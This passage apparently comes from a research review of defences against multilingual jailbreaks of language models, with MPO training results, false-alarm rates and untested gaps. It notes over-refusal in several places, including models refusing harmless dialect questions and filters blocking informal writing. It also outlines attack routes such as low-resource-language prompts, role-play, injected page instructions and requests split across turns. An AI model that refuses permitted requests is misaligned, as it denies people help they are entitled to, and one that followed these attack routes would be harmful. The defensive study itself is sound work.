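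reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe reply − average log-probability per token of the unsafe reply

A larger gap means a stronger preference for the safe reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili. The attack success rates were 9%, 15% and 57%, respectively.

Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

(β × gap in the other language − original gap in English)²

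The constant β controls the scale. If β is 1, the quantity for Swahili starts at (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.3, and reaches zero when the Swahili gap equals the English one. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's English activations.

For training, Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply, which they translated into six languages with Google Translate. They then tested the models on Deng and colleagues' requests and on CSRT, Yoo and colleagues' mixture of ten languages. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

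| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% → 2.2% | 2.5% → 0.6% |
| Korean | 52.4% → 4.8% | 14.6% → 7.0% |
| Bengali | 49.5% → 12.4% | 20.3% → 16.5% |
| Swahili | 37.8% → 10.8% | 14.6% → 7.9% |
| Ten-language mixture | 18.1% → 1.6% | 4.8% → 1.9% |

The English target seems to help most where the model's refusals are weak. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method, used the same translated examples without this target. It reduced the average attack success rate against Llama from 31.9% to 14.7% but left the rate for Swahili almost unchanged at 37.1%. MPO, which uses the target, reduced the average to 6.0%.

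The result for mixed languages is encouraging because each training example used only one language. But Llama also became much safer in English, and its Korean rate fell well below the original English rate. MPO therefore did more than bring other languages up to the English standard, and it may have made the model more likely to refuse in general.

Such a change could also make the model refuse harmless requests, as happened when Arditi and colleagues strengthened the refusal direction. Llama's average score on a general knowledge test in the six languages barely changed, from 45.4% to 44.7%. That is evidence against a broad loss of ability, but the test doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

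Part of the improvement may also come from clearer refusals. An attack counted as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, so replacing an irrelevant reply with a refusal would lower the attack success rate without preventing any harmful answer.

Training can also make models easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which training multilingual models to copy another model's refusals raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points. Removing ambiguous refusals from the training data reduced this effect.

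### Harmless informal writing

It is hard to tell from these studies how often a defence would block ordinary informal messages. The harmless prompts for MLJailDe and the codebook filter were translations in standard script. In *BanglaShield*, language models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the harmless prompts in Bangla script, but most of the paper's harmless prompts followed templates, so this rate is weak evidence of how the models would treat everyday writing.

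Two findings give reason to expect more false alarms in real use. In *Mizan*, Claude Fable 5 refused some harmless questions about Iraqi dialect, and Aswal and Jaiswal's results suggest that a filter that blocks unusual text would also block harmless messages.

A better test would use harmless messages that people had actually written in romanised, misspelled or mixed text, including some on sensitive subjects such as medicines and crime. Researchers could compare each message with a version in standard spelling and script. If a filter blocked 1% of the standard versions and 8% of the originals, it would mainly be wrongly blocking people who write informally.

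### Changes without a tested defence

Of these defences, plain translation has the best evidence, some of which covers mixed languages, romanised Bangla and logical formulas. None of the experiments tests a defence against phonetic misspelling or local adaptation outside English. Training a detector on locally written examples might help with local details, but translated English attacks include no examples of harms that exist only in another society.

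Role-play and persuasion are also largely untested. Jiang and colleagues may have included some role-play in their jailbreaks, but they do not report results separately for each kind of attack. A useful test would pair harmful stories with harmless ones in the same language, because a detector could otherwise score well by flagging every story.

Maiorano's tutor study shows how pattern rules against prompt injection can fail in Portuguese. A detector that looks for harmful requests can also fail, because an injected instruction may be harmless. To catch such an instruction, the detector would have to distinguish the user's text from the page's text.

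In a conversation, a defence needs to consider each message together with the earlier ones. If a customer asks about flour in one message, fermentation in another and baking times in a third, a filter that checks each message separately may not detect a request for the secret recipe. Translating each message into English would not change this.
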